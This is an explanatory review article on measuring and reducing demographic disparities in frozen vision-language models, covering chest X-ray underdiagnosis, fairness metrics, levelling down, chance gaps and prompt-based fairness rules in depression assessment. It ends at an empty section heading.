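# Using explanations to reduce group disparities in vision-language models without retraining them

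## What does it mean to correct a group disparity in a frozen model?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that processes images and text together. People use VLMs to search photo collections, caption pictures, answer questions about a scene and read medical scans. These models learn from very large sets of images and text, mostly from the web or hospital archives. They can work less well for some demographic groups than for others, or associate a group with a trait or an occupation. A *group disparity* is any difference between demographic groups in how well a model performs or how often it gives a certain output.

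The direct way to correct a group disparity is to retrain the model with better-balanced data or a penalty for unequal results, but many users of VLMs cannot do this. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to reduce disparities in a *frozen* model, meaning that the correction doesn't change the model's own weights (the numbers it learned in training). Some of these methods start from an explanation of the model's output, such as the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, or a feature inside the network that responds to women's faces. Researchers hope that knowing what drives a disparity will make it possible to remove it without retraining.

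### Two kinds of model, and why few users can retrain them

Contrastive VLMs score how well an image and a text match. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million image-text pairs. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for a sentence. Training makes the two lists more similar for matching pairs and less similar for mismatched ones. The trained model can rank photographs by how well they match a search phrase. It can also do "zero-shot" classification, sorting images into categories without labelled examples by choosing the category whose description fits best. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) lists search and zero-shot classification as the natural uses of contrastive VLMs.

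Generative VLMs write text answers to open questions about an image, usually by connecting an image encoder to a large language model. Medicine has both contrastive and generative models. In a review of bias in medical VLMs, Mehda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) describe MedCLIP, which follows CLIP's design, and LLaVA-Med, which follows instructions and answers questions. A contrastive model returns only a score and cannot explain its reasoning in text, so any explanation has to come from its inputs or its internal activity.

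Many users cannot retrain a model because its weights are closed. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on radiology cases through the companies' programming interfaces, so they could compare prompts but could not access the networks' internals. Models with open weights can be retrained, but only by those who can pay for the computing. In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) say that most debiasing work starts from a finished model because pre-training is expensive, and Mehda and colleagues say that most clinical sites lack the means to retrain one.

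To rebalance a dataset, a developer also needs demographic labels for the people in it, which web-scale datasets do not include. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race or ethnicity of nearly 200 million people detected in one such dataset. These labels are guesses from appearance. On the team's validation images, two human annotators agreed only moderately about race or ethnicity (a Cohen's kappa of 0.654, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the classifier did about as well.

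Getting demographic labels by asking people directly is expensive. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, collected photographs with consent and self-reported demographics. They paid almost $308,500 for 28,703 images, of which they released 10,318, and about $450,000 more in fixed costs. The total was roughly $74 per released image, not counting researchers' time. Freezing the model reduces the number of labels needed, but measuring a disparity still requires some. A test set needs thousands of labelled images, while a training set may need millions.

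### A chest X-ray model that missed disease more often in some groups

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies CheXzero, a contrastive model built from CLIP and trained on chest X-rays and their radiology reports. To diagnose pneumonia, CheXzero compares an X-ray with the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". The team ran it on about 859,000 images from five datasets in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. All five record sex and age, but only two record race.

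The team was mainly concerned about underdiagnosis, or calling a sick patient healthy, which can delay treatment. For a given disease, they measured it by the false negative rate, the share of patients with the disease whom the model misses. For the label "no finding", they used the false positive rate, the share of sick patients whom the model labels "no finding".

On 666 X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, CheXzero roughly matched or outperformed three board-certified radiologists. Its AUC was 0.917 for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the central part of the chest), 0.938 for fluid around the lungs and 0.919 for lung opacity. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. Yet for all three conditions, the model's underdiagnosis rates differed more between groups than the radiologists' did. The paper reports p-values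 as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶ for this comparison, but they probably come from comparing resampled versions of the same 666 images, and they are of little use for predicting how large the gap would be in new patients.

In the larger datasets, the model's error rates varied by group. On the MIMIC dataset from Boston, the model wrongly cleared women, patients aged 18 to 40 and Black patients more often than others, and Black women more often still. The rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by around 20 percentage points. On the Spanish dataset, the gap between the sexes exceeded 5 points for 31 of the 48 findings examined, and the gap between the youngest and oldest adults exceeded 20 points for 45. The largest gaps are less reliable because they are based on few images. The widest sex gap, 24.1 points for multiple nodules, is based on 102 images, and a reported 100-point age gap for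 tracheostomy tubes is based on 163.

Studies of medical vision-language models differ on which group disparities they find. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested CheXzero and five similar models and found clear gaps by age and smaller ones by sex and race. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), which also tested generative models such as MedGemma, found no sex or age disparity after correcting for the number of comparisons, but it used noisy labels and did not examine race.

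The disagreement may come partly from what each team measured. Sourget and colleagues compared how well each model ranks patients within a group, which does not depend on a cut-off. Yang and colleagues compared error rates at one cut-off for everyone, and report that the groups with the most underdiagnosis tended to have the least overdiagnosis. One would expect this pattern if the model ranked patients reasonably well in every group but the shared cut-off fell at a different point in each group's range of scores. Wrongly clearing a patient does the same harm whether the cause is poor ranking or a poorly placed cut-off, but the two causes may need different remedies.

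Yang and colleagues also looked for a cause. They froze CheXzero and trained a simple classifier to predict patients' demographics from its internal activity on 480 X-rays. The classifier identified female patients with an AUC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78, while radiologists looking at the same images did barely better than chance on race. The team suggests that this encoding might cause the underdiagnosis. Sourget and colleagues could also recover demographics from all six of their models, but they caution that a network can contain information without using it for a diagnosis. Any method that looks for demographic features inside a model therefore has to show that the model uses them for diagnosis.

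### Where bias enters

Mehda and colleagues sort biases in a medical VLM by the stage at which they enter. Some are in the data before training. For example, only 1.4% of patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas are Asian. Others arise when training aligns images with text. Contrastive training treats every mismatched image and report as unrelated, even when the two patients have much the same disease. Hospitals' notes are also often too long for the text encoder, so developers have a language model shorten them, which can remove details that would have shown the similarity. Mehda and colleagues report that this happens disproportionately with minority patients' records. The rest appear only in use, for instance when demographic details in the prompt shift the model's threshold for a diagnosis.

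Evidence for the first and last of these stages is fairly direct. Girrbach and colleagues counted how often each gender appeared in images whose captions contained particular words, and a linear fit on those counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP. For the last stage, *Hearsay* (2026) examined medical VLMs that received a text description of a patient but no image. Earlier work had found that such models produce a diagnosis anyway, and *Hearsay* found that the diagnoses varied with the demographic text, a bias that correcting the image side alone could not remove.

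In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) built 29 versions of CLIP into systems for captioning and answering questions, to test whether a model's bias before adaptation predicts its bias in the finished system. They found no consistent correlation across 28 combinations of bias measures and demographic attributes. A disparity therefore has to be measured on the task where it matters.

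### Unequal accuracy and biased association

The X-ray study describes a *performance disparity*, meaning that the model is right less often for some groups. *Association bias* is a tendency to link a group with a trait or occupation, whether or not any answer is wrong. Xiang and colleagues found a lot of it in both kinds of VLM. CLIP gave people who use "he" a gender-neutral label with probability 0.69, compared with 0.38 for people who use "she", as if men were the default. When the researchers asked BLIP-2, a generative model, why a person was likeable, it often gave answers such as "because she is a woman".

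*CLIP the Bias* (2024) measures association bias between gender and occupation as an average over a set of occupations $\mathcal{Y}$:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}} |p(y\mid \text{man}) - p(y\mid \text{woman})|$$

Here $p(y\mid \text{man})$ is the average probability that CLIP gives to occupation $y$ for images of perceived men. The formula does not include anyone's actual job, so it cannot measure whether CLIP's answers are correct.

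Reducing a model's biased associations with a group does not necessarily reduce differences in how well it performs across groups. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) shows this with a thought experiment. In a population of northerners, easterners, westerners and southerners, each group uses the name of one other group as a negative word, and nobody uses their own group's name. Southerners, for example, write "northern" when they dislike something. A classifier that learns to detect sentiment from this text will associate "northern" with negativity, which looks like a bias against northerners. If an engineer removes the association, the classifier does worse on text by southerners, because the word did signal their displeasure, and no better on text by northerners, who never write it. Cabello and colleagues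 also compared standard measures of association bias and empirical fairness across widely used language models and found no correlation.

This applies only partly to VLMs. In the thought experiment, the errors affect the writers, while the association concerns the people they write about. In an image task, these are often the same people. If CLIP associates "CEO" with men, that association can cause a search for CEOs to miss women who are CEOs. So a method that weakens associations may also even out performance across groups, but evaluators still have to measure whether it does.

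### Measuring the gap

Let $y$ be the true label, $\hat{y}$ the model's prediction, and $A$ the group, with $A=1$ for the majority and $A=0$ for the minority. Chiang, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR_XAI*, a study of depression assessment with VLMs, use three measures that recur throughout this literature. The *accuracy gap* is the difference in how often the model is right:

$$|P(\hat{y}=y\mid A=1) - P(\hat{y}=y\mid A=0)|$$

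The *equal opportunity gap* looks only at people who truly have the condition, and compares the share whom the model detects (the true positive rate):

$$|P(\hat{y}=1\mid y=1,A=1) - P(\hat{y}=1\mid y=1,A=0)|$$

The *disparate impact ratio* ignores the truth and compares how often the model gives a positive prediction, so 1 is parity:

$$\frac{P(\hat{y}=1\mid A=0)}{P(\hat{y}=1\mid A=1)}$$

An invented example shows how far they can diverge. A model screens 100 people from each group for a disease.

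| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, detected | 36 | 12 |
| Sick, missed | 4 | 8 |
| Healthy, false alarm | 6 | 4 |
| Healthy, cleared | 54 | 76 |

The model is right for 90 people in the majority and 88 in the minority, so the accuracy gap is only 0.02. But it detects 36 of 40 sick people in the majority (0.90) and 12 of 20 in the minority (0.60), an equal opportunity gap of 0.30. The missed cases have little effect on the minority's accuracy because so many people in that group are healthy. The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, so the 0.30 gap is also the underdiagnosis disparity that Yang and colleagues measure for a disease.

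The model gives a positive prediction to 42 people in the majority and 16 in the minority, so the disparate impact ratio is 0.16/0.42, or about 0.38. Even a perfect model would score only 0.50, because the disease is half as common in the minority. In a diagnostic task, pushing this ratio to 1 can mean diagnosing healthy people in one group or missing sick people in another. Any of these measures can also improve for bad reasons, for example because the model gives everyone the same answer.

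Image search needs a different measure, since a query like "a photo of a CEO" has no single right answer. *Max Skew* takes the top $k$ images that a model retrieves and finds the most over-represented group:

$$\text{MaxSkew@}k = \max_{a}\ \log\frac{f_a}{f'_a}$$

Here $f_a$ is group $a$'s share of the retrieved images and $f'_a$ is its target share. A score of 0 means the results match the target. If 70% of the results show men and the target is 50%, the score is log(0.7/0.5), or about 0.34. An and colleagues multiply the score by 100 and average it over many queries. They report 33.7 for an unmodified CLIP on gender and occupations, which is about the same skew as in this example.

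Researchers have to choose a target share for each group. *SANER* (2024), which describes a debiasing method for CLIP, gives every group an equal share, whereas Ramos and colleagues use each group's share of the whole image collection. If the collection and the search results are both 70% men, the results would score 0.34 under the first rule and 0 under the second. *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (2023) applies the measure to pairs of attributes, such as race and gender, which can expose a skew that neither attribute shows alone.

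### Explanations, and where to act on them

Researchers use different kinds of explanation for this purpose. Written reasoning, or *chain-of-thought*, is text that a generative model produces before its answer. It is easy to obtain but may not be *faithful*, meaning it may not reflect what determined the output. *Attribution* gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. Chiang and colleagues, for example, use it to find inputs that both matter to a diagnosis and correlate with gender. A third approach is to look for internal features, which are patterns of activity in the network that respond to, say, older faces.

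Chiang and colleagues also grade the explanations. An explanation is good if it is based on valid clinical evidence from the prompt, and bad if it invents evidence, contradicts the data or relies on demographics. Their measure, ΔREF, is the difference between two groups in the share of good explanations. It can show that a model's explanations are better for one group than the other, but it is also zero when the explanations are equally bad for both groups.

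A correction can change the prompt, the model's internal activity or its weights. Anyone who can use a model can change its prompt, even if the model is closed. Chiang and colleagues add *fairness rules*, which tell the model to ignore gender and race and apply the same standards to everyone. Yang and colleagues instead named the patient's group in CheXzero's prompt, which reduced disparities for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia. *Activation steering* changes the model's internal activity while it runs, which requires access to the network but leaves the weights unchanged. Changing the weights means retraining or fine-tuning, which serves here as the comparison.

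Chiang and colleagues aim to reduce disparities "without task-specific fine-tuning". Read strictly, the phrase excludes updating the VLM's weights on examples of the task, but it allows earlier training in the same field and some uses of labelled data. CheXzero, for example, was trained on hospital X-rays before it was frozen. For the prompts in *FAIR_XAI*, the researchers selected facial and vocal measurements by how informative each was about the diagnosis, which required diagnostic labels. In a second set of experiments, they kept the VLM's text encoder frozen but trained a new classifier on its output with a fairness penalty, so the system that made the diagnosis had learned the task even though the VLM had not changed.

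Other methods also learn from data but leave the VLM itself frozen, so they belong with the methods for frozen models. An and colleagues train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small added network that rewrites a model's internal activity as many features, few of them active at once. They train it on faces or captions without demographic labels, but they need those labels afterwards to find out which features respond to which group. *SANER* trains a small layer added to CLIP on about 170,000 image-caption pairs. Some steering methods learn their settings from examples. All these methods require data, computing and access to the network's internals, so someone who rents a closed model through a programming interface can't use them.

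## When does a smaller gap mean a fairer model?

Researchers judge a correction mainly by how much it shrinks the gap between groups. But the gap can shrink while the model's assessments of individual people stay the same or get worse. This happens if the decision threshold moves, if the model starts giving everyone the same answer, or if the model gets worse for the better-served group. In a small test set, the gap can also shrink by chance.

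### Moving the threshold

Suppose a model gives each patient a score for a disease and flags everyone who scores above a threshold. In both groups, healthy patients' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). Ill patients score N(1,1) in group A but only N(0.5,1) in group B, so the model separates ill from healthy patients less well in group B. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution, the true positive rates at threshold $t$ are

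$$\text{TPR}_A = 1-\Phi(t-1), \qquad \text{TPR}_B = 1-\Phi(t-0.5)$$

| | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold −2 | Threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients detected, group A | 0.60 | 0.999 | 0.02 |
| Ill patients detected, group B | 0.40 | 0.994 | 0.01 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Healthy patients flagged, each group | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.001 |
| AUC, group A | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
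| AUC, group B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The gap almost vanishes at a threshold of −2, but only because the model flags nearly everyone, including 98% of healthy patients, and at a threshold of 3 because it flags almost no one. The AUC, which measures how well the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, stays lower for group B.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes/no judgements, calls the ability to tell two classes apart *sensitivity* and the threshold for answering yes the *criterion*. Some evidence suggests that prompts mostly affect the criterion. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined how language models judge whether a text was written by AI, using prompts meant to make one answer more likely. The criterion moved reliably in all 14 comparisons where the answers were not already at an extreme, while sensitivity moved reliably in only 3. Models also differ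 in their default criterion. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), 18 of 21 language models answered yes less often than the stated rule warranted, and nearly all kept this tendency when the researchers reworded the question. Both studies tested language models, and VLMs may respond differently. Still, a fairness rule in a prompt could plausibly close a gap just by making a model more likely to answer yes.

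Some threshold changes help people. If group B alone gets a threshold of 0.25, the model detects 60% of its ill patients, the same as in group A. But it also flags 40% of group B's healthy patients instead of 23%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the harm of a missed case and of a false alarm, so a study has to report both error rates.

### Giving everyone the same answer

A model that gives everyone the same answer treats all groups alike but is useless. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) reports what looks like an example. One task was to decide whether a person's face is visible in a photo, which is true of 33% of the images. CLIP was right 33.1% of the time, about what it would score by always answering yes. Yet it scored 98.9 out of 100 for giving men and women positive predictions at equal rates, and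 98.7 for equal error rates. A debiased version scored 99.8 on both, with an accuracy of 33.3%.

An ordinary classifier trained for the task had lower parity scores, 95.4 and 96.5, and an accuracy of 67.6%. This accuracy is much higher than CLIP's, but a model that always answered no would get about 67%. High raw accuracy, like high parity scores, can therefore come from a model that gives every input the same answer.

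A model can also have a small gap between groups while answering questions it should decline. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight VLMs on photographs of faces, with questions about hiring, law and healthcare. For some questions, such as whether a person is a doctor or a nurse, the only sound answer was "Cannot tell". Llama-3.2-Vision gave some other answer to 99% of the questions about roles and statuses that a face cannot settle. That rate differed between groups by only 0.7 percentage points, the smallest difference of any model tested.

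When a model rarely gives a certain answer, two groups' rates can have a small gap but a large ratio. InternVL3 gave adverse answers to healthcare questions, such as calling a person sick, for 0.9% of Black faces and 0.1% of Asian faces. The gap is 0.8 percentage points, but the first rate is nine times the second. The test set had 171 Asian faces and six healthcare questions with an adverse answer, so 0.1% is about one answer out of 1,026. One more adverse answer would have roughly halved the ratio. Khazaie and colleagues recommend reporting gaps and ratios together, but they give no confidence intervals for either.

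### Levelling down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term *levelling down* for reducing a disparity by making a model perform worse for the better-served group. In the earlier screening example, a model detected 36 of 40 sick people in the majority and 12 of 20 in the minority. If it missed 12 more sick people in the majority, it would detect 60% in both groups, and the equal opportunity gap would be zero without anyone in the minority being better off.

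Developers can cause this unintentionally. If they ask for equal detection rates with the smallest loss of accuracy, the best solution usually raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. In the example of groups A and B, with equal numbers of ill and healthy patients and a separate threshold for each group, the most accurate thresholds detect 69% of ill patients in A and 60% in B. The most accurate way to equalise the rates is to detect 66% in both, which lowers A's rate by 3 percentage points. Raising B's rate to 69% and leaving A's unchanged would make overall accuracy only about 0.05 percentage points lower than detecting 66% in both.

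Tan and colleagues therefore require "fairness without harm", meaning that a correction must not raise any group's error above its level under a well-tuned ordinary model. They applied this test to 13 methods, most of which change how an image classifier is trained, on up to seven datasets each. Of the 90 method-dataset pairs, 29 improved results for both groups on the test images and 39 worsened them for both. Some of the losses were small because, when no version of a method passed, the team chose the one closest to the ordinary model. A method that directly penalises the gap during training worsened results for both groups on five of the seven datasets and did not improve both groups' results on any.

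Comparisons between models need the same check. In recognising wavy hair, Gemma 3 had an accuracy gap between men and women of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for a classifier trained on the task. But for the gender on which each model was less accurate, Gemma scored 72.2% and the trained classifier scored 83.8%.

### Gaps that come from chance

Suppose a test set contains 12 people with a condition in each of two groups, and the model detects each of them with probability 0.7. The model is perfectly fair, but the observed rates will usually differ. The difference between them has a standard deviation of

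$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{12}+\frac{0.7\times0.3}{12}}\approx 0.19$$

The average absolute value of a roughly normal distribution centred on zero is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the average gap here is about 0.15. The gap would be at least 0.25 in about 26% of such test sets. A correction that makes the model detect just two more people in the worse-served group can reduce the gap from 0.25 to 0.08.

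The average chance gap shrinks slowly as the test set grows, since halving it takes four times as many cases. At a detection rate of 0.7, reducing the average chance gap to 0.05 takes about 107 true cases per group, and reducing it to 0.02 takes about 670. Adding groups increases the chance gap if the study reports the difference between the best and worst groups. With five groups of 12 true cases each, a perfectly fair model would show a gap of about 0.3 on average.

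An absolute gap can't be negative, so chance pushes it upwards, and averaging over many tests does not remove this error. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) proves this for several common measures of disparity and warns that developers may give up more accuracy than necessary to remove a gap that is partly noise.

Small samples can also hide a real disparity. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how large a disparity must be to reach statistical significance in a group of a given size. In a group of only a few people, even an extreme disparity may not reach significance. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of how fairness audits fail, points out that a clean result looks the same whether there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small.

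### Comparing a gap with that of a perfectly fair model

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *FRAME*, compare each observed gap with the gap that a perfectly fair model would show on the same test set. They start from the model's overall AUC, $\hat{A}$, and assume that it is the true AUC for every group. For each group $j$, with $n_j^+$ ill and $n_j^-$ healthy cases, they draw a random AUC from the distribution $F$ that sampling alone would produce. They then record the difference between the highest and lowest group, and repeat the process 2,000 times. The average is the *fair-model reference*:

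$$r=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_j A_j-\min_j A_j\right],\qquad A_j\sim F(\hat{A},n_j^+,n_j^-)$$

For a detection rate or a false positive rate, the calculation uses a binomial distribution instead. It needs only the overall performance and the group counts, so it works on published results without access to the model.

The team assembled 702,206 images, of which about 650,000 were chest X-rays and the rest were photographs of skin and scans of the retina. Their main analysis paired each of 10 frozen image encoders with each of 13 chest X-ray findings, giving 130 combinations. The gap expected by chance was a median 41% of the race gap in AUC and 22% of the age gap. The race gap was larger than chance would produce in 79 of the 130 combinations, and the age gap in 116. So a good part of the race gap could be noise, while most age gaps were real.

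They also checked 89 gaps from nine published studies. Of the 53 gaps in detection or false positive rates, 40 exceeded their reference, compared with one of the 36 gaps in AUC. This contrast is less clear because 20 of the AUC gaps come from a single abdominal CT study whose smallest groups had 75 to 127 cases. With groups that small, a gap below the reference is weak evidence of equal performance.

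The team's own experiments give better evidence that gaps in error rates and in ranking can have different causes. Before correction, the median race gap in detection rates was 0.177. Giving each race group its own threshold cut this gap by a median of 0.075, but the median change in the AUC gap was zero. This fits the earlier explanation of why Yang et al. and Sourget et al. disagreed about chest X-ray models.

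*FRAME* also tests possible causes of a gap by editing the features, the numbers an encoder produces for each image, and then training a new disease classifier on them. One edit, *demographic-signal injection*, adds a pattern that marks a patient's race group and is unrelated to disease. If the mere presence of racial information causes the gap, this edit should widen it. The other edit, *disease-signal removal*, deletes disease information for four of the five race groups to test whether having less informative features for some groups widens the gap.

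On the RAD-DINO encoder, the injection raised the AUC for predicting race from 0.87 to 0.94, but the race gap in diagnosis stayed at 0.077. Removing disease information raised the gap to 0.118. On another encoder, the injection again made no significant difference to the gap. The removal did not weaken disease detection there, so it could not show how losing disease information affects the gap.

The injection experiment doesn't rule out racial information as a cause of the underdiagnosis that Yang and colleagues measured. For a fixed linear classifier, adding the same pattern for everyone in a group shifts all their scores equally, so neither their ranking nor the group's AUC can change. The team did retrain the classifier and still found no significant change, but an equal shift in a group's scores would alter its detection rate at a shared threshold. The injected pattern was also unrelated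 to disease, whereas a model may learn a shortcut from a real correlation between racial information and disease.

Deleting racial information with an erasure method called LEACE brought the prediction of race down to chance. It reduced the race gap in AUC by a median of only 0.012 and lowered the AUC for disease by more, 0.030. Across nine correction methods, the median reduction in the race gap without a substantial loss of diagnostic performance was 0.005. Pretraining the same encoder from different random seeds changed the gap more, by a median of 0.012.

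Only two of the six X-ray sources record race, and the team put all patients from the other four in the category "Other". A gap between "Other" and the remaining groups may therefore reflect differences between hospitals. The reference is also probably too small, because it treats several X-rays of one patient as independent.

### What a study should report

A study should report the uncertainty in each gap, and a confidence interval around an absolute gap is not enough. *DUCX* (Xu, Jin and Li, 2026) audited systems in which a language model uses several tools to answer questions about chest X-rays. For one system, it reports a 3.2-point accuracy gap between men and women, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.1. The interval excludes zero, but it would probably do so even with no real difference, because it was calculated from absolute gaps in resampled data, which are never negative. An interval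 for the signed difference, men minus women, avoids this problem. To show that a correction worked, a study also needs an interval for the change in the gap, calculated by resampling the same people before and after the correction.

The test set should be large enough to reveal the smallest gap that matters. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference between detection rates of 0.7 and 0.6, a study needs about 350 true cases in each group. If 5% of people have the condition, that means about 7,000 people per group. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) gives formulas for calculating the required size and finds that it varies widely between fairness measures.

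Evaluations should report each group's accuracy alongside a measure that accounts for chance. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, is 0.5 for any model that always gives the same answer. In the threshold example, moving the threshold from 0.75 to −2 lowers balanced accuracy from 0.69 to 0.51 in group A and from 0.59 to 0.51 in group B, so the apparent gain in fairness comes with a loss in the model's ability to distinguish positive from negative cases. Evaluations should also report the rate of positive predictions in each group before and after the correction, to show whether the model shifted towards positive or negative answers. Readers can use these figures together to detect levelling down, which they can't detect from the gap alone.

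Studies should also check several group attributes, since correcting a disparity in one may leave or worsen a disparity in another. *A Fairness Audit of Medical Imaging Foundation Models* tested three frozen encoders on scans for blood clots in the lungs and found that the largest disparity was by age, which earlier work on the same dataset had not reported. The models missed 63–80% of cases in patients aged 18 to 40, compared with 31–41% in those aged 75 to 90. Two of the three models ranked patients in the younger group barely better than chance, so a new threshold would not have fixed the problem.

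Checking combinations of attributes in addition to single ones splits the test set into smaller groups, which makes the estimates noisier. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes fairness measures based on hypothesis tests, partly to give developers a reason to collect more data on small groups. A study that runs many such tests must correct for the number of tests, or some gaps will look significant by chance.

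## Do fairness rules and a request to reason close the gap?

The easiest way to correct a frozen model is to add a few sentences to the prompt telling it to ignore gender and race and to reason before it answers. Chiang and colleagues tested both instructions together on two small VLMs that judged whether people were depressed. The new prompt did not reliably narrow the gaps between groups. The one time it closed a gap, it did so by making the model miss more depressed people in the group it had served better.

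### What the models received

The models were Qwen2-VL-2B, with 2 billion parameters, and Phi-3.5-Vision, with 4.2 billion. Software measured each person's facial movements, gaze and voice, and the researchers put a selection of these measurements into the prompt as text, after a line stating the person's demographics. The models received no images or audio. The researchers chose this design to avoid confusing perception errors with bias in reasoning, so the experiment cannot show whether the same prompt would help with bias that arises when a model processes an image of a face.

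The first dataset, AFAR-BSFT, comes from *Small but Fair! Fairness for Multimodal Human-Human and Robot-Human Mental Wellbeing Coaching* (Cheong, Spitale and Gunes, 2024). It covers 11 people, each filmed in four weekly sessions with a wellbeing coach, though technical faults ruined three of the 44 recordings. Two annotators classed seven participants as men and four as women, and eight as white and three as non-white. The second dataset, E-DAIC, contains 275 interviews with people who also filled in a standard depression questionnaire. It records gender but not race. The prompting results cover 56 people.

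In the E-DAIC version, the ordinary prompt asks the model to classify the person using only the measurements, and to give a confidence score and a brief justification. The new prompt adds a request to reason from the measurements in a separate block before giving the label. It also adds four rules:

- Judge only by the clinical measurements.
- Disregard demographic factors such as gender and race.
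- Hold every participant to the same standard.
- Correct any demographic assumption before deciding.

The first rule mostly repeats the ordinary prompt. The new parts are the explicit mention of demographics and the reasoning before the answer.

### Results before and after the new prompt

In this table, "flagged" means the model called the person depressed. Kappa measures agreement with the true labels beyond chance, so 0 is no better than chance.

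| Dataset and model | Prompt | Flagged | Accuracy | Kappa | Equal opportunity gap, gender | Equal opportunity gap, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFAR-BSFT, Qwen2-VL | Ordinary | 39 of 41 | 0.585 | 0.020 | 0.071 | 0.056 |
| | New | 6 of 34 | 0.529 | 0.155 | 0.417 | 0.467 |
| AFAR-BSFT, Phi-3.5 | Ordinary | 30 of 41 | 0.561 | 0.047 | 0.086 | 0.333 |
| | New | 28 of 41 | 0.512 | −0.041 | 0.229 | 0.000 |
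| E-DAIC, Qwen2-VL | Ordinary | 54 of 56 | 0.339 | 0.032 | 0.000 | – |
| | New | 55 of 56 | 0.321 | 0.016 | 0.000 | – |
| E-DAIC, Phi-3.5 | Ordinary | 14 of 56 | 0.804 | 0.511 | 0.069 | – |
| | New | 29 of 56 | 0.679 | 0.366 | 0.097 | – |

### The coaching sessions

On AFAR-BSFT, Qwen2-VL went from calling almost everyone depressed to flagging only six of 34 sessions. It had detected 23 of 24 depressed sessions before, but then detected only 5 of 20. Chiang and colleagues describe the rise in kappa as a notable improvement in diagnostic quality, but it is based on just those six sessions, five of which were flagged correctly. A model that picked six of the 34 sessions at random would get at least five right about 19% of the time.

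Seven sessions are missing from the second count, four of them with depressed participants, and the paper does not explain why. Qwen2-VL may have reached its output limit of 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) while reasoning, before it gave a label. Phi-3.5 had the same limit, though, and lost no sessions. If Qwen2-VL had labelled all seven, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 0.44 to 0.61, so even the reported drop in accuracy is uncertain.

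The paper reports gaps and ratios between groups but not each group's counts. The counts of detected depressed sessions below are worked out from the paper's totals, and they reproduce every accuracy gap, equal opportunity gap and disparate impact ratio it reports for these sessions.

| Model and prompt | White | Non-white | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, ordinary | 17 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 13 of 14 | 10 of 10 |
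| Qwen2-VL, new | 2 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 12 | 4 of 8 |
| Phi-3.5, ordinary | 12 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 11 of 14 | 7 of 10 |
| Phi-3.5, new | 12 of 18 | 4 of 6 | 8 of 14 | 8 of 10 |

Qwen2-VL's racial gap grew because the model now missed nearly all the depressed sessions of white participants and a smaller share of the others. Chance could also explain this. If the five correct detections were spread at random across the 20 depressed sessions, at least three would be in the non-white group about 7% of the time. That figure is too low because the calculation treats sessions with the same person as independent, and the non-white group has only three people.

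When the prompt changed, the accuracy gap between men and women shrank from 0.196 to 0.083, but the gap in detection rates grew from 0.071 to 0.417. The model now missed 11 of the 12 sessions in which men were depressed but correctly cleared all ten in which they were not, so its accuracy for men stayed at about half. The paper reports a disparate impact ratio of 0.109 for gender, which by its own definition should mean that the model flagged women far less often than men. The counts match that figure only if the ratio is inverted, because the model flagged 1 of 22 sessions with men and 5 of 12 with women.

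For Phi-3.5, the racial gap in detection fell from 0.333 to zero. The detection rate for white participants did not change, while the rate for non-white participants fell from six of six to four of six. This is levelling down, and it resulted from a change in only two sessions. The gender gap more than doubled.

The depression labels for AFAR-BSFT may have been reversed, though the papers don't give enough information to confirm this. The dataset has no diagnoses. Participants rated their own mood after each session, and Cheong and colleagues split the sessions into 17 with low positive affect (few pleasant feelings) and 26 with high. That totals 43, two more than the 41 usable recordings. Low positive affect goes with depression, so one would expect about 17 depressed sessions and 24 others, but Chiang and colleagues count 24 depressed sessions and 17 others. If the labels were reversed,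 the new prompt lowered Qwen2-VL's kappa from about −0.01 to −0.20 and raised Phi-3.5's from −0.04 to 0.04. Phi-3.5 would then be the model that improved and Qwen2-VL the one that got worse, the opposite of the reported result.

### The interviews

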